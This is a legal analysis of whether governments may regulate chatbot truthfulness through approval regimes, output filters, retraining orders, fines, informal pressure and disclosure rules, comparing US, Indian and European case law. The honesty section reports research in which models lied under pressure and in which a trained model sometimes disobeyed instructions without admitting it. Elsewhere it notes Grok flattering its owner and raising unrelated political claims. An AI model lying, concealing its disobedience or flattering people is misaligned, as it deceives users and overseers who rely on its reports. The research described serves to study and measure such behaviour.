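A government can enforce a clear list of forbidden answers by fining a developer after its chatbot gives one, such as a misquoted official poverty rate, or by requiring software that blocks those answers before they reach anyone. If the required software counts as a prior restraint, a measure that stops speech before it occurs, American courts will be far more hostile to it than to the fine. But a developer that fears the fine may well install the same software on its own.

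### Near, Freedman and Alexander

Jay Near and Howard Guilford published the *Saturday Press*, a viciously antisemitic Minneapolis newspaper that accused the police of colluding with Jewish gangsters. A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge permanently barred the two men from publishing such a paper. They could have avoided the order by proving that their charges were true and made with good motives. Some of the charges had substance, and according to Teaching American History's introduction to *Near v. Minnesota*, the paper exposed crimes that led to a local gangster's conviction.

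In 1931 the Supreme Court threw out the order by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes considered it censorship to make publishers prove the truth to a judge or stop publishing, and said the result would be the same if every charge in the paper were false. Officials whom the paper had libelled could sue. He allowed a few exceptions, such as for the sailing dates of troop ships, obscenity and incitement to violence, but not for falsehood. Justice Butler dissented, arguing that the old complaint about prior restraint concerned licensing officials with arbitrary power, whereas here a judge had acted after legal proceedings.

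*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a Baltimore exhibitor who showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him for not submitting it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction but still let states require that films be submitted in advance. It required the censor to prove that a film is unprotected speech, and to either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. Any ban before a judge rules must be as brief as possible, and a final ruling must follow promptly.

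Maryland's system had none of these safeguards. One distributor had waited four months for a first court ruling, and the state's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case. Chicago later promised exhibitors a hearing within five days of their answer, but the Supreme Court ruled against the city in 1968 because its rules did not guarantee a prompt decision after the hearing.

*Alexander v. United States* (1993) dealt with punishment after the fact. Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen shops and cinemas in Minnesota that sold or showed pornography. After a jury found four magazines and three videotapes obscene, a judge sent him to prison for six years, fined him $100,000, and confiscated his businesses and almost $9 million. Alexander argued that the confiscation silenced him as effectively as the order in *Near* had silenced the *Saturday Press*.

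Six justices agreed that the confiscation was not a prior restraint. The U.S. Supreme Court reserved that term for official orders that forbid particular communications in advance, and noted that Alexander could open a new shop the next day with other money. It conceded that cautious booksellers might now remove lawful books from their shelves, but this did not change its conclusion. Justice Kennedy objected in dissent that shopkeepers would have to choose every item with the survival of the whole business in mind.

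### Four measures against a false answer

If courts treat a chatbot's output as speech, the outcome under these cases depends on whether the government requires approval before release, requires a filter, orders retraining, or imposes a fine.

A federal agency that had to approve a model's truthfulness before its release could argue that governments inspect medicines before sale, and that a popular chatbot may repeat an error millions of times before anyone notices. Under *Freedman*, a state may sometimes demand material in advance. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large events in parks without the *Freedman* safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what anyone would say there. A test of whether a chatbot leaks its users' passwords might be treated similarly.

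A test of truthfulness could not, because the agency would have to read the chatbot's answers and judge them. The safeguards would also be nearly impossible to apply. A film board can watch a whole film before trying to persuade a judge that it is obscene, but an agency could show a judge only a sample of a model's answers, and refusing approval would block all the true ones too. Requiring approval for truthfulness would almost certainly be an invalid prior restraint.

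A law that requires an output filter is much harder to classify. The filter stops an answer before the user sees it, though no judge has found that answer false. The developer could also owe a penalty for omitting the filter, even if its chatbot had never said anything untrue. Maryland similarly convicted an exhibitor over a lawful film.

Filtering rules are arguably not prior restraints, because the developer runs the filter and no official reads the answers. Every law against a kind of speech applies to words that nobody has yet spoken. Newspapers pay lawyers to check articles for libel before printing them, but this does not make libel law a prior restraint.

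Whether a filtering rule restrains speech in advance depends largely on who decides what the filter blocks. If a legislature bans misquoting the ministry's poverty rate and lets developers decide how to comply, the law looks like ordinary punishment after the fact. If an agency sends developers a list of claims to block and adds to it every week, officials are suppressing particular statements without going to court, as *Freedman* forbids.

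Even the law without a list may produce a very strict filter. Suppose an answer about poverty earns the developer one cent and each false answer brings a $10,000 fine. The developer then does better to refuse whenever the chance of a fine exceeds one in a million, which is a level of caution few legislatures would order directly.

*Alexander* mostly accepts this problem. The Court's distinction still matters in practice, because a developer that faces only a fine can decide to give the answer and make the state prove it false. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that expression suppressed by a prior restraint never surfaces for anyone to defend, and the same is true when a law requires a filter. A smaller company might risk the fine, but a large one with cautious lawyers may never do so, and for its users the two laws could have the same effect.

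The label "prior restraint" also matters less than lawyers on either side suggest. A ban on protected speech has to pass strict scrutiny with or without it, and in *Smith v. California*, the case about booksellers and obscene books, the Court acted against self-censorship without relying on the label. The label matters most for speech that the state may punish, such as defamation, because restraining that speech in advance can be unconstitutional even when punishing it afterward is not.

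An order to retrain may punish the way a developer built a model or try to control what the model says. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that it accused of misleading customers about facial recognition, and required the company to delete algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures. That requirement resembles *Alexander*, since Everalbum lost a tool for past misconduct but could lawfully build another. An order to keep retraining a chatbot until it stops saying that poverty rose would resemble *Near*, because a court would be using past statements to forbid future ones.

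The government's best reply draws on defamation law. The California Supreme Court held in 2007 that a judge may forbid someone to repeat a specific statement after a trial has shown it to be defamatory, and several other American courts agree. The US Supreme Court has not settled the question. If a chatbot falsely accused a named economist of taking bribes, a court that follows this rule might order the developer to stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation. Retraining would be a clumsy way to do that, because it can change unrelated answers and may not remove the falsehood completely. An order that forbade only the accusation and let the developer choose the method would restrain less speech than an order to retrain the model.

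To impose a fine after a false answer, the state must identify the answer, prove that it was false, and prove whatever fault the law requires. Under *Alexander*, even a ruinous fine is not a prior restraint, though it may be unconstitutional for other reasons.

| Measure | Why it might be a prior restraint | Why it might not be | Likely American answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a model's truthfulness | Nobody may use the model until officials approve its answers | Governments inspect other products before sale | Prior restraint, and almost certainly invalid |
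| Required output filter | It stops answers that no judge has examined | The developer, not an official, applies it | Unsettled; probably a prior restraint if officials list the claims |
| Order to retrain | It forbids future answers because of past ones | It may punish past misconduct, or follow a trial about one statement | Depends on whether the order is aimed at what the model says |
| Fine after a false answer | Developers will filter heavily to avoid it | The state must first prove that an answer was false | Later punishment |

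### Threats that work like orders

Officials can sometimes get a filter through informal pressure, without any of these measures. The leading case on such pressure is the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. It sent distributors lists of "objectionable" publications, including the novel *Peyton Place*, and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. It usually added that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions and that the police also had the lists.

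One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. A police officer usually visited soon after each notice to ask what the firm had done. By then, the firm had generally collected the unsold copies and returned them to the publishers. The state called the notices legal advice, although its attorney general admitted that several of the listed books were not obscene.

The Court ruled eight to one for the publishers. Silverstein could have ignored the notices without breaking any law, but the Court found that the firm had complied out of fear. The Court called the scheme a system of prior restraints with no hearing and no review by a judge. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought a distributor who disagreed could go to court or wait for a prosecution. Either would be a lot to ask of a wholesaler over a few paperbacks, or of an AI company over a few answers about presidents.

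In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressured insurers to drop it. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent insurers and banks guidance letters encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed, holding that a plaintiff must describe conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably take as a threat of official action meant to punish or suppress speech.

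Officials may still criticise speech as harshly as they like. To distinguish criticism from coercion, courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Congressional Research Service notes that the line is not always clear. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurrence that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since all law enforcement involves some coercion, and that a court must also ask how the threat suppressed or punished speech. The NRA established the principle but lost its damages claim in 2025 because an appeals court held that the law had not been clear enough when Vullo acted.

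### Missouri's letters about a ranking

In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, complained about ChatGPT's ranking of presidents on antisemitism. He also wrote to Google, Microsoft and Meta. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, describes the letters as demands for information on whether the companies had trained their chatbots to distort history while advertising them as neutral. The release accuses four chatbots of giving misleading answers, but the passage Reason quotes names only three that ranked Trump last.

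Bailey would argue that an attorney general may investigate false advertising. Even opponents of truth mandates accept that, and under *Bantam Books*, law enforcement officers may give honest advice about how to obey a valid law. If one of the companies had advertised neutrality while telling its raters to mark down praise of Trump, Bailey would have had a reasonable case.

Most of the evidence suggests otherwise. Bailey could investigate and sue the companies, and Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes the letters as threatening to do so under the law on deceptive business practices. *‘Show us the code’* (2025), in the conservative online magazine American Thinker, reports that he also invoked a "neutral publisher" protection under Section 230, although that law does not require neutrality. In the press release, he complained of "censorship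 targeted at our President", which suggests he wanted different answers and not merely more honest advertisements.

Even if a company may have broken consumer law, that would not excuse a government threat aimed at its speech. Everyone in *Vullo* agreed that the insurance programmes were illegal, but the Court still allowed the NRA's claim to proceed.

FIRE says the letters no doubt put considerable pressure on OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that any company changed its chatbot because of them. A company might not need such evidence to sue. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order stopping the Texas attorney general from pursuing a consumer-law investigation of Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because he had probably opened it in retaliation for the group's reporting.

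A judge applying *Vullo* would probably find the Missouri letters coercive. But the letters were not clearly a prior restraint, because Bailey is not known to have told any company which answers to remove. If a company had responded by blocking all rankings of presidents, it would have acted much as Silverstein did when it stopped distributing *Peyton Place*.

### Is the FTC's draft a prior restraint?

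Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the FTC's draft statement on hidden steering is itself a prior restraint, even though it is not legally binding. They rely on *Bantam Books*, where a state commission's notices had no legal force either.

This is too broad a reading of the case. The Supreme Court distinguished Rhode Island's notices from a purely advisory bulletin about weighing scales, which an earlier decision had treated as harmless. The notices named particular books and went to the firms that sold them, and a police officer then visited those firms. The FTC's draft quotes some companies' marketing but does not list any answers to remove. In it, the agency mainly warns companies that it may sue them later for deception, and a warning about later punishment is not normally a prior restraint.

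In response to the FTC's claim to override state law, the three groups also argue that a policy statement cannot impose legal duties by itself. The two arguments are compatible, because a threat can frighten a company without creating a duty. But if the statement has no legal force, the groups have to prove the threat from other evidence.

Some of their evidence is good. They contrast the administration's punishment of Anthropic with its treatment of xAI, whose chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and absurdly flattered Elon Musk. They know of no federal investigation of xAI over these incidents, and the Pentagon gave the company a $200 million contract. A developer could reasonably conclude that its politics will affect how officials treat it. But the Pentagon and the White House, not the FTC, took most of the actions against Anthropic.

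Another of their examples is weaker. They suggest that the FTC's 2025 request for complaints about social media censorship led Meta to loosen its rules on slurs against gay and transgender people. Meta had already announced looser rules in January 2025, the month before the request.

The draft could become part of an unlawful scheme, depending on how the FTC followed it up. In *Vullo*, the guidance letters mattered because the regulator had also allegedly made a private threat. If an FTC official sent a developer the final statement with a list of objectionable answers about poverty, that would closely resemble what Rhode Island did.

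In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act. It would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, changing or removing generated speech, but it would not let them sue a state attorney general like Bailey.

### India: censorship in advance can be lawful

K.A. Abbas, an Indian film-maker and journalist, made a short documentary, *A Tale of Four Cities*, which contrasted the lives of rich and poor in India's largest cities and included scenes of prostitution in Bombay. At first the censors would approve it only for adults. The government then offered to allow general release if he cut some scenes. The government dropped its demands after he sued, but Abbas continued the case to challenge film censorship itself.

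In *K.A. Abbas v. Union of India* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld the censorship of films before release. Chief Justice Hidayatullah reasoned that films stir the emotions more deeply than other kinds of art, and the Court treated advance censorship as a form of restriction that could be reasonable. During the case, the government promised to set time limits and to let film-makers appeal to an independent body. It created an appeal tribunal in the 1980s but abolished it in 2021, so film-makers must now appeal to a High Court.

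India's courts protect print more strongly. In 1950 the Supreme Court struck down an order that made a Delhi weekly submit certain articles for approval. In *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994), it held that officials who feared being defamed by a murderer's autobiography could not stop a magazine from publishing it. As in *Near*, they could sue only after publication.

A government that wanted to approve chatbots in advance would compare them to films, while a developer would compare them to magazines. On 1 March 2024, a week after the dispute over Gemini's answer about Prime Minister Modi, India's ministry for information technology told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Two weeks later, after the industry protested, it dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead.

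Even if a court accepted the comparison with film, *Abbas* would not justify a rule about truth. Film censors, too, may restrict speech only on the eight grounds in Article 19(2), so an Indian government could perhaps require advance checks for incitement to violence, but not for wrong answers about poverty.

### Europe: a perishable commodity and a blocked thesis

In the 1980s British courts stopped the *Observer* and the *Guardian* from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 does not forbid prior restraints but that their dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny". The judges observed that news is a perishable commodity and that even a short delay may remove all its value.

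The Court narrowly accepted the injunctions for the first year, when the information was still largely secret. It unanimously found a violation for the period after July 1987, because by then anyone could buy the book in the United States. A state that ordered chatbots to suppress a claim that users could easily find in newspapers would have the same difficulty justifying its order.

*Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) shows how an overly broad block can cut off unrelated sites. A Turkish court wanted to block one website that it thought insulted the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The site used Google Sites, a free hosting service, and the telecommunications authority said it could only block the whole service. Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own site, where he kept his academic work. The Strasbourg court unanimously found a violation. It said that such a ban needs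 a strict legal framework that limits its scope and gives judges effective control over it, and that the Turkish courts had not considered the effect on everyone else.

An output filter that blocked all discussion of poverty in order to suppress one claim would do similar damage.

### The EU court's test for filters

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which is separate from the Strasbourg court, has given the most detailed ruling on automatic filters. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for users' infringing uploads unless the platforms make best efforts to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Poland argued that this forced platforms to filter every upload in advance and so violated freedom of expression.

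In case C-401/19, decided in April 2022, the court agreed with Poland that the largest platforms could not comply without automatic filters, and that such filters restrict expression. It nevertheless upheld the directive because of its safeguards. The directive forbids platforms to block lawful uploads, such as quotations and parodies. Copyright owners must supply the information needed to identify their works, and users can complain and go to court. A filter that does not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also may not require a platform to block material if the platform would have to assess the content independently to establish that it is illegal.

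A developer would struggle to build a falsehood filter that meets this standard. A copyright filter compares an upload with a song or film the owner has supplied. Nobody can supply a comparable reference for most claims about poverty, so the developer would have to decide for itself whether they are true, which is the kind of assessment the court ruled out.

Filtering is most suitable for a sentence that a court has already found unlawful, such as Grok's claim that the campaign group Campact depends on public money. In a 2019 case about insults on Facebook, the EU court allowed national judges to order a platform to remove identical posts, and equivalent ones that the platform could recognise without assessing them independently. A filter could apply a court's ruling in the same way, but it would still have to let a chatbot report that Grok had made the claim and that a court had forbidden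 it.

Software that searches for fixed phrases cannot make that distinction, but a filter built on a modern language model often can. It could usually tell Holocaust denial from a history lesson about it. This ability is the best reason to think filters may eventually meet the court's test for some falsehoods. But a filter can correctly identify the context of a disputed claim and still not determine whether the claim is true.

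When forbidden claims are rare, even an accurate filter can also block more lawful answers than forbidden ones. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a forbidden claim, and a filter correctly classifies 99% of both forbidden and lawful answers. Out of a million answers, it will block 990 forbidden ones and 9,990 lawful ones, or about ten lawful answers for every forbidden one. The court did not say how many mistakes are too many, but that filter would be hard to defend.

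Users would also find it hard to use the safeguards. Unless the developer has to disclose it, someone who asks a chatbot about poverty may not know that a filter removed the economist's argument from the answer, whereas a person whose video disappears from a platform knows it is gone and can complain.

A filter that checked whether a chatbot had correctly quoted the ministry's latest poverty rate would have the best chance. It could compare the number with a published table, but it would still need to detect when the chatbot was giving last year's rate, an outside economist's estimate, or a figure the ministry had published by mistake and later withdrawn.

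## What governments may do about honesty training and output filtering

A statement is true if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker has reason to believe. A chatbot that reports last year's poverty survey in good faith is honest even if the survey turns out to have missed a million poor households. Another chatbot might tell students that poverty is rising but tell ministry officials that it is falling, because the officials seem to want to hear that. This chatbot is dishonest even if poverty is falling.

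A tester can catch the second chatbot just by comparing its answers with one another, without knowing the poverty rate. A government that cannot require AI models to give true answers might therefore hope to require them to be honest.

### An early proposal

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered both honesty and truthfulness as standards in *Truthful AI* (2021) and preferred truthfulness. Outsiders can check a statement against evidence more easily than they can determine what a model believes, and an honest model can still make false statements if its beliefs are wrong.

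"Truthful AI", a 2021 paper, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Some institutions would certify systems before release, and others would judge complaints afterwards. The paper warned that political interests might capture these bodies and use them for censorship and propaganda.

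That warning has held up better than the proposed standard, at least where legislation is concerned. A body judging negligent falsehoods would have to decide whether a chatbot should have treated the ministry's survey as unreliable. If the government appointed the body, the ministry would have a strong interest in who sat on it. American courts would also treat compulsory certification of truthfulness as a prior restraint. A private certifier that companies could ignore would avoid these constitutional problems.

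### Testing honesty without an answer key

Researchers have since found ways to test honesty separately from accuracy. For *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues asked each model factual questions in several neutral settings and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then put the model under pressure, for example by telling it to act as the publicist of a festival accused of swindling its customers, and counted a lie if it contradicted its earlier answer. They scored accuracy by comparing the belief with the known answer. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models of the time lied often.

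A tester could do the same with poverty by asking a neutral question, then asking it again after telling the model that it works for the ministry. But a model that had learned the ministry's view from thousands of press releases would pass this test, because it would give the same answer both times. It is also debatable whether a model that plays a publicist on request is lying. The person who gave the instruction knows the model is playing a role, though readers of the press release may not.

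Developers can also train for honesty without taking a position on politics. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. The researchers could check this report against what the model had done. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not reduce the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed without admitting it in about 4% of cases.

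### Does a rule on honesty escape the objections to a rule on truth?

A law that forbade chatbots to assert anything they have reason to disbelieve would not require anyone to publish an official poverty figure, and it would permit a chatbot to sincerely side with the ministry's critics. Such a law would avoid the worst feature of India's fact-check unit, which let the government decide whether its critics were right.

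In the United States, however, the law would still have to overcome *Alvarez*, in which the Supreme Court protected a man who lied about having won a medal. A general ban on machine dishonesty would also cover fiction and debating practice unless the legislature exempted them. In India, neither dishonesty nor falsity is among the eight grounds for restricting speech. The law would have a better chance in Germany, where the constitutional court does not protect claims that the speaker knows to be false, but a court would still have to decide what a model "knows".

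A rule based on what a model has "reason to believe" can also reintroduce an official view of the facts. If a model relies on a ministry's survey, someone has to decide whether the survey is a good enough reason. A regulator also needs the correct answers to check whether the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Testers can limit this problem by using questions with settled answers and by checking whether a model's answers change under pressure. They cannot do this for every subject, so it is constitutionally safer for a government to fund honesty tests, or ask companies about them, than to punish dishonest answers.

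### Research and public testing

Funding research on honesty is the least intrusive tool. A government may also run its own tests of chatbots and publish the results, since it is then speaking for itself. If it reports that a chatbot flatters officials about poverty, the developer is free to ignore or dispute the report.

Government funding for research is lawful almost everywhere, but politics can affect it. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights. An American agency has wide freedom to choose which subjects it funds, but a researcher could sue if it withdrew a grant to punish a viewpoint. The agency also may not use a grant to control what the researcher says outside the funded work.

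### What a company can be made to disclose

American law treats an order to publish information as a regulation of speech, so even a disclosure rule needs justification. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, which many readers would not have distinguished from fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. The decision created an exception that lets states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their own services.

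The word "uncontroversial" was important in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled 5–4 for the centres because the notice advertised the state's services rather than their own, and because abortion was not an uncontroversial topic.

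*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that lower courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones despite disagreement over the danger. Courts later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide (a chemical in some cooked foods) and glyphosate (a weedkiller) because scientists disagreed about the risk.

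If the lenient test doesn't apply, a rule on commercial speech faces intermediate scrutiny, the test for limits on truthful advertising, and must not go further than necessary. A rule that compels non-commercial speech usually faces strict scrutiny and fails.

### xAI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 has become the main test of these rules for AI. Since January 2026 it has required developers to publish a summary of their training data on at least 12 topics, including the data's sources and approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a brief summary the next day. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is vague.

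Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He thought it probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries would help people compare models before choosing one. xAI argued that California's real target was bias in training data, but its evidence came from a supporter of the bill, and Bernal found nothing in the law that required reports on bias or was designed to steer a model's answers. In response to xAI's claim that the word "dataset" was vague, he noted that the company used it throughout its own complaint, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

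California's victory was narrow. Bernal suggested that the required facts might well be uncontroversial, but he declined to use the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny, found it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the ruling, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" in a filing that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes. It has the support of a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, whose brief, described in the Knight Institute's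 *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about products. Legal experts worry that a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws too, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports.

The best clue to the outcome is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a Ninth Circuit ruling of 9 November on two California climate laws. A divided panel thought the state could probably make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but probably not emissions by their suppliers and customers. The panel also thought the second law, on the financial risks of climate change, was likely invalid because it compelled "subjective ideological assessments", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). That law would have required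 companies to predict future legislation and reputational harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

That ruling is preliminary, and the panel did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, but the ruling probably still helps California against xAI. Although other people wrote most of Grok's training text, xAI chose the datasets and knows what they are. A law that required xAI to predict how its data might harm public debate would look much more like the risk reports.

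### System prompts and written policies

A legislature worried about hidden steering could require developers to publish their system prompts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think such a rule may survive a constitutional challenge because companies would be disclosing text that already exists and would not have to take sides. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts.

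The wording of a disclosure rule would matter. California's AB 587 required social media companies to report how their terms of service defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). The Ninth Circuit blocked those reports in 2024 but suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. A state could therefore ask for the whole system prompt, but it should not ask a developer to explain how its chatbot handles "misinformation about poverty".

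A published prompt may reveal less than customers expect. It would expose an instruction to favour the ministry's figure, but not a slant the model acquired in post-training. The three groups acknowledge that researchers disagree about how reliably such instructions control a model.

India's most useful precedent is *Union of India v. Motion Picture Association* (1999), in which the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring cinemas to show short educational films before the main feature. The Court reasoned that compulsory material does not violate free speech if it helps people make informed decisions, but that compulsory propaganda might. A system prompt fits the first description. The Indian Constitution also allows the state to regulate business "in the interests of the general public", which is much broader than the eight grounds for restricting speech.

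European law already requires more disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation rules. The European Court of Human Rights also gives states more freedom to regulate commercial information than political debate. It would probably uphold a duty to publish system prompts if the duty protected trade secrets.

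### Would the FTC's notice force a confession?

Under the FTC's draft, a company that steers its model can avoid liability for deception with a prominent notice. Szóka and colleagues object that the notice would make companies label themselves as partisans. A developer that trains its chatbot to mention racial gaps when it discusses poverty presumably thinks this improves the answers, but the FTC would have the developer "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation call such a notice a "profession of belief" and compare it to a flag salute.

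Whether they are right depends on what the notice has to contain, and the draft does not prescribe any wording. A notice that reads "We train this chatbot to mention differences between racial groups when it discusses poverty" could qualify as factual, because it describes what the company did and a court could check it against the training instructions. A judge might still find the subject too controversial for the *Zauderer* test. A notice that reads "This chatbot puts equity ahead of accuracy" would very probably be unconstitutional, because it makes the company accept its critics' opinion of its work.

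In *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), a federal appeals court made a similar distinction. Listerine's maker had advertised the mouthwash for decades as a remedy for colds. The FTC ordered it to state in future advertisements that Listerine would not prevent colds or sore throats, and to begin the sentence with "Contrary to prior advertising". The court upheld the correction but struck out that phrase, because the correction would work without humiliating the company.

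The FTC could answer its critics by accepting the first kind of notice. But its draft seems to require more, since a plain description of the training might not convince customers that the chatbot isn't giving its best answer.

### Reporting test results

A test score is a fact about a company's own product, like its emissions, but choosing the test can involve a political judgement. If a state makes developers publish their scores on a questionnaire about "ideological bias", each company has to spread the state's idea of what bias is. Requiring results from tests that a developer already runs or advertises would be safer. Existing benchmarks also have weaknesses, and a court may doubt that an unreliable score informs anyone.

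An honesty test such as MASK avoids the need for an official answer on poverty because it compares a model's answers with each other. A state could ask developers whether they run such a test and what the results were. Requiring a passing score would be harder to defend, because a developer whose model failed would have to change the model's answers.

Required reports would also be weaker evidence of deception than advertisements. Szóka and colleagues point out that the FTC presumes an advertised claim matters to customers because the company chose to make it. That reasoning does not apply to a statement the law required.

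The EU's AI Act requires providers to assess the serious risks of some models, but it does not set a test of political truthfulness, even for those models. India has no comparable duty to assess risks. If the Indian Parliament created one, an Indian court would probably treat it much like a duty to disclose system prompts.

### False statements about real people

Liability for a specific false statement is more intrusive because it penalises the answer itself, but it is also the most familiar of these tools. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, which opposes most new AI laws on speech, accepts that states may punish fraud and defamation whether or not someone used AI.

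A legislature could adapt defamation law to chatbots by making a developer liable if someone proves that a chatbot's answer about them is false and damaging, and the developer then fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from repeating it. In the United States, a public figure would also have to prove that the developer knew the answer was false or was reckless about its truth, and a complaint alone would not prove that. German courts already order companies to stop repeating such statements, whether or not the companies were at fault. Indian defamation law could also cover a chatbot's answers, although it is unclear whether the developer could claim an intermediary's protection.

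### Filters for content that is already illegal

In the United States, a filtering law can be unconstitutional even if it targets child pornography. A 2002 Pennsylvania law let the state's attorney general make internet providers block websites containing such material. Providers trying to block fewer than 400 sites also blocked more than a million innocent ones that shared their internet addresses. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal judge struck the law down, partly because a single judge could approve a block without hearing from the site's owner.

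A chatbot filter can be much more precise, but it is hard to define what a government may legally require it to block. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children, because producing them harmed no real child. Some of that material is illegal as obscenity, but judging whether something is obscene requires considering the whole work. A filtering requirement would therefore be safest if it were limited to copies of material that a court has already found illegal. Developers may still choose to block far more.

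India accepts filtering duties more readily. Indian law bans advertisements for tests to find out a foetus's sex, and in 2016 the Supreme Court held Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to an undertaking to block the advertisements automatically. In Europe, a filter that blocks a statement a court has already forbidden could meet the EU top court's test for copyright filters.

### Lists of claims

A government that lists the claims a chatbot must make or avoid is dictating its answers. Courts in the United States would almost certainly strike down a list of forbidden claims about poverty, or a duty to call the government's policy a success. They would be much more likely to uphold a required warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, because it describes the product. India's courts would ask which of the eight constitutional grounds for restricting speech a ban served, and *Motion Picture Association*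 would count against a duty to praise government policy. European states could forbid a chatbot to deny the Holocaust, but they could not forbid it to contradict a government ministry.

| Tool | Settled law | Prediction: United States | Prediction: India | Prediction: Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and public testing | US agencies may choose what to fund, but may not control a recipient's other speech | Valid, unless officials use grants to punish a viewpoint | Valid | Valid |
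| Publishing system prompts and existing policies | US: factual, uncontroversial disclosures can be valid. India: so can duties that inform people. EU: training summaries are compulsory | Probably valid, but *xAI v. Bonta* could change this | Probably valid | Probably valid if trade secrets are safe |
| Reporting test results | No known ruling on AI test scores | Probably valid for tests a company already runs; doubtful for a state's test of bias | Probably valid under an Act of Parliament | Probably valid |
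| Liability for a specific false statement | All three allow defamation claims | Valid, but fault is hard to prove | Possible; the developer's protection is uncertain | Courts will often order the company to stop |
| Filters for illegal content | US: a broad blocking law failed in a trial court. EU: copyright filters are valid with safeguards | Valid only if very precise | Probably valid for clearly illegal material | Valid if lawful content gets through |
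| Lists of required or forbidden claims | India: the fact-check unit's labels failed. Europe: bans on Holocaust denial are valid | Fails, apart from factual notices about the product | Fails for claims that are merely false | Fails, apart from a few proven and harmful falsehoods |

### Two model rules

The first of these rules would probably survive in all three legal systems:

1. A company whose chatbot has more than a million monthly users must publish its system prompt and any written policy it already has on how the chatbot should answer.
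2. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would help people defeat security measures, if it marks each removal.
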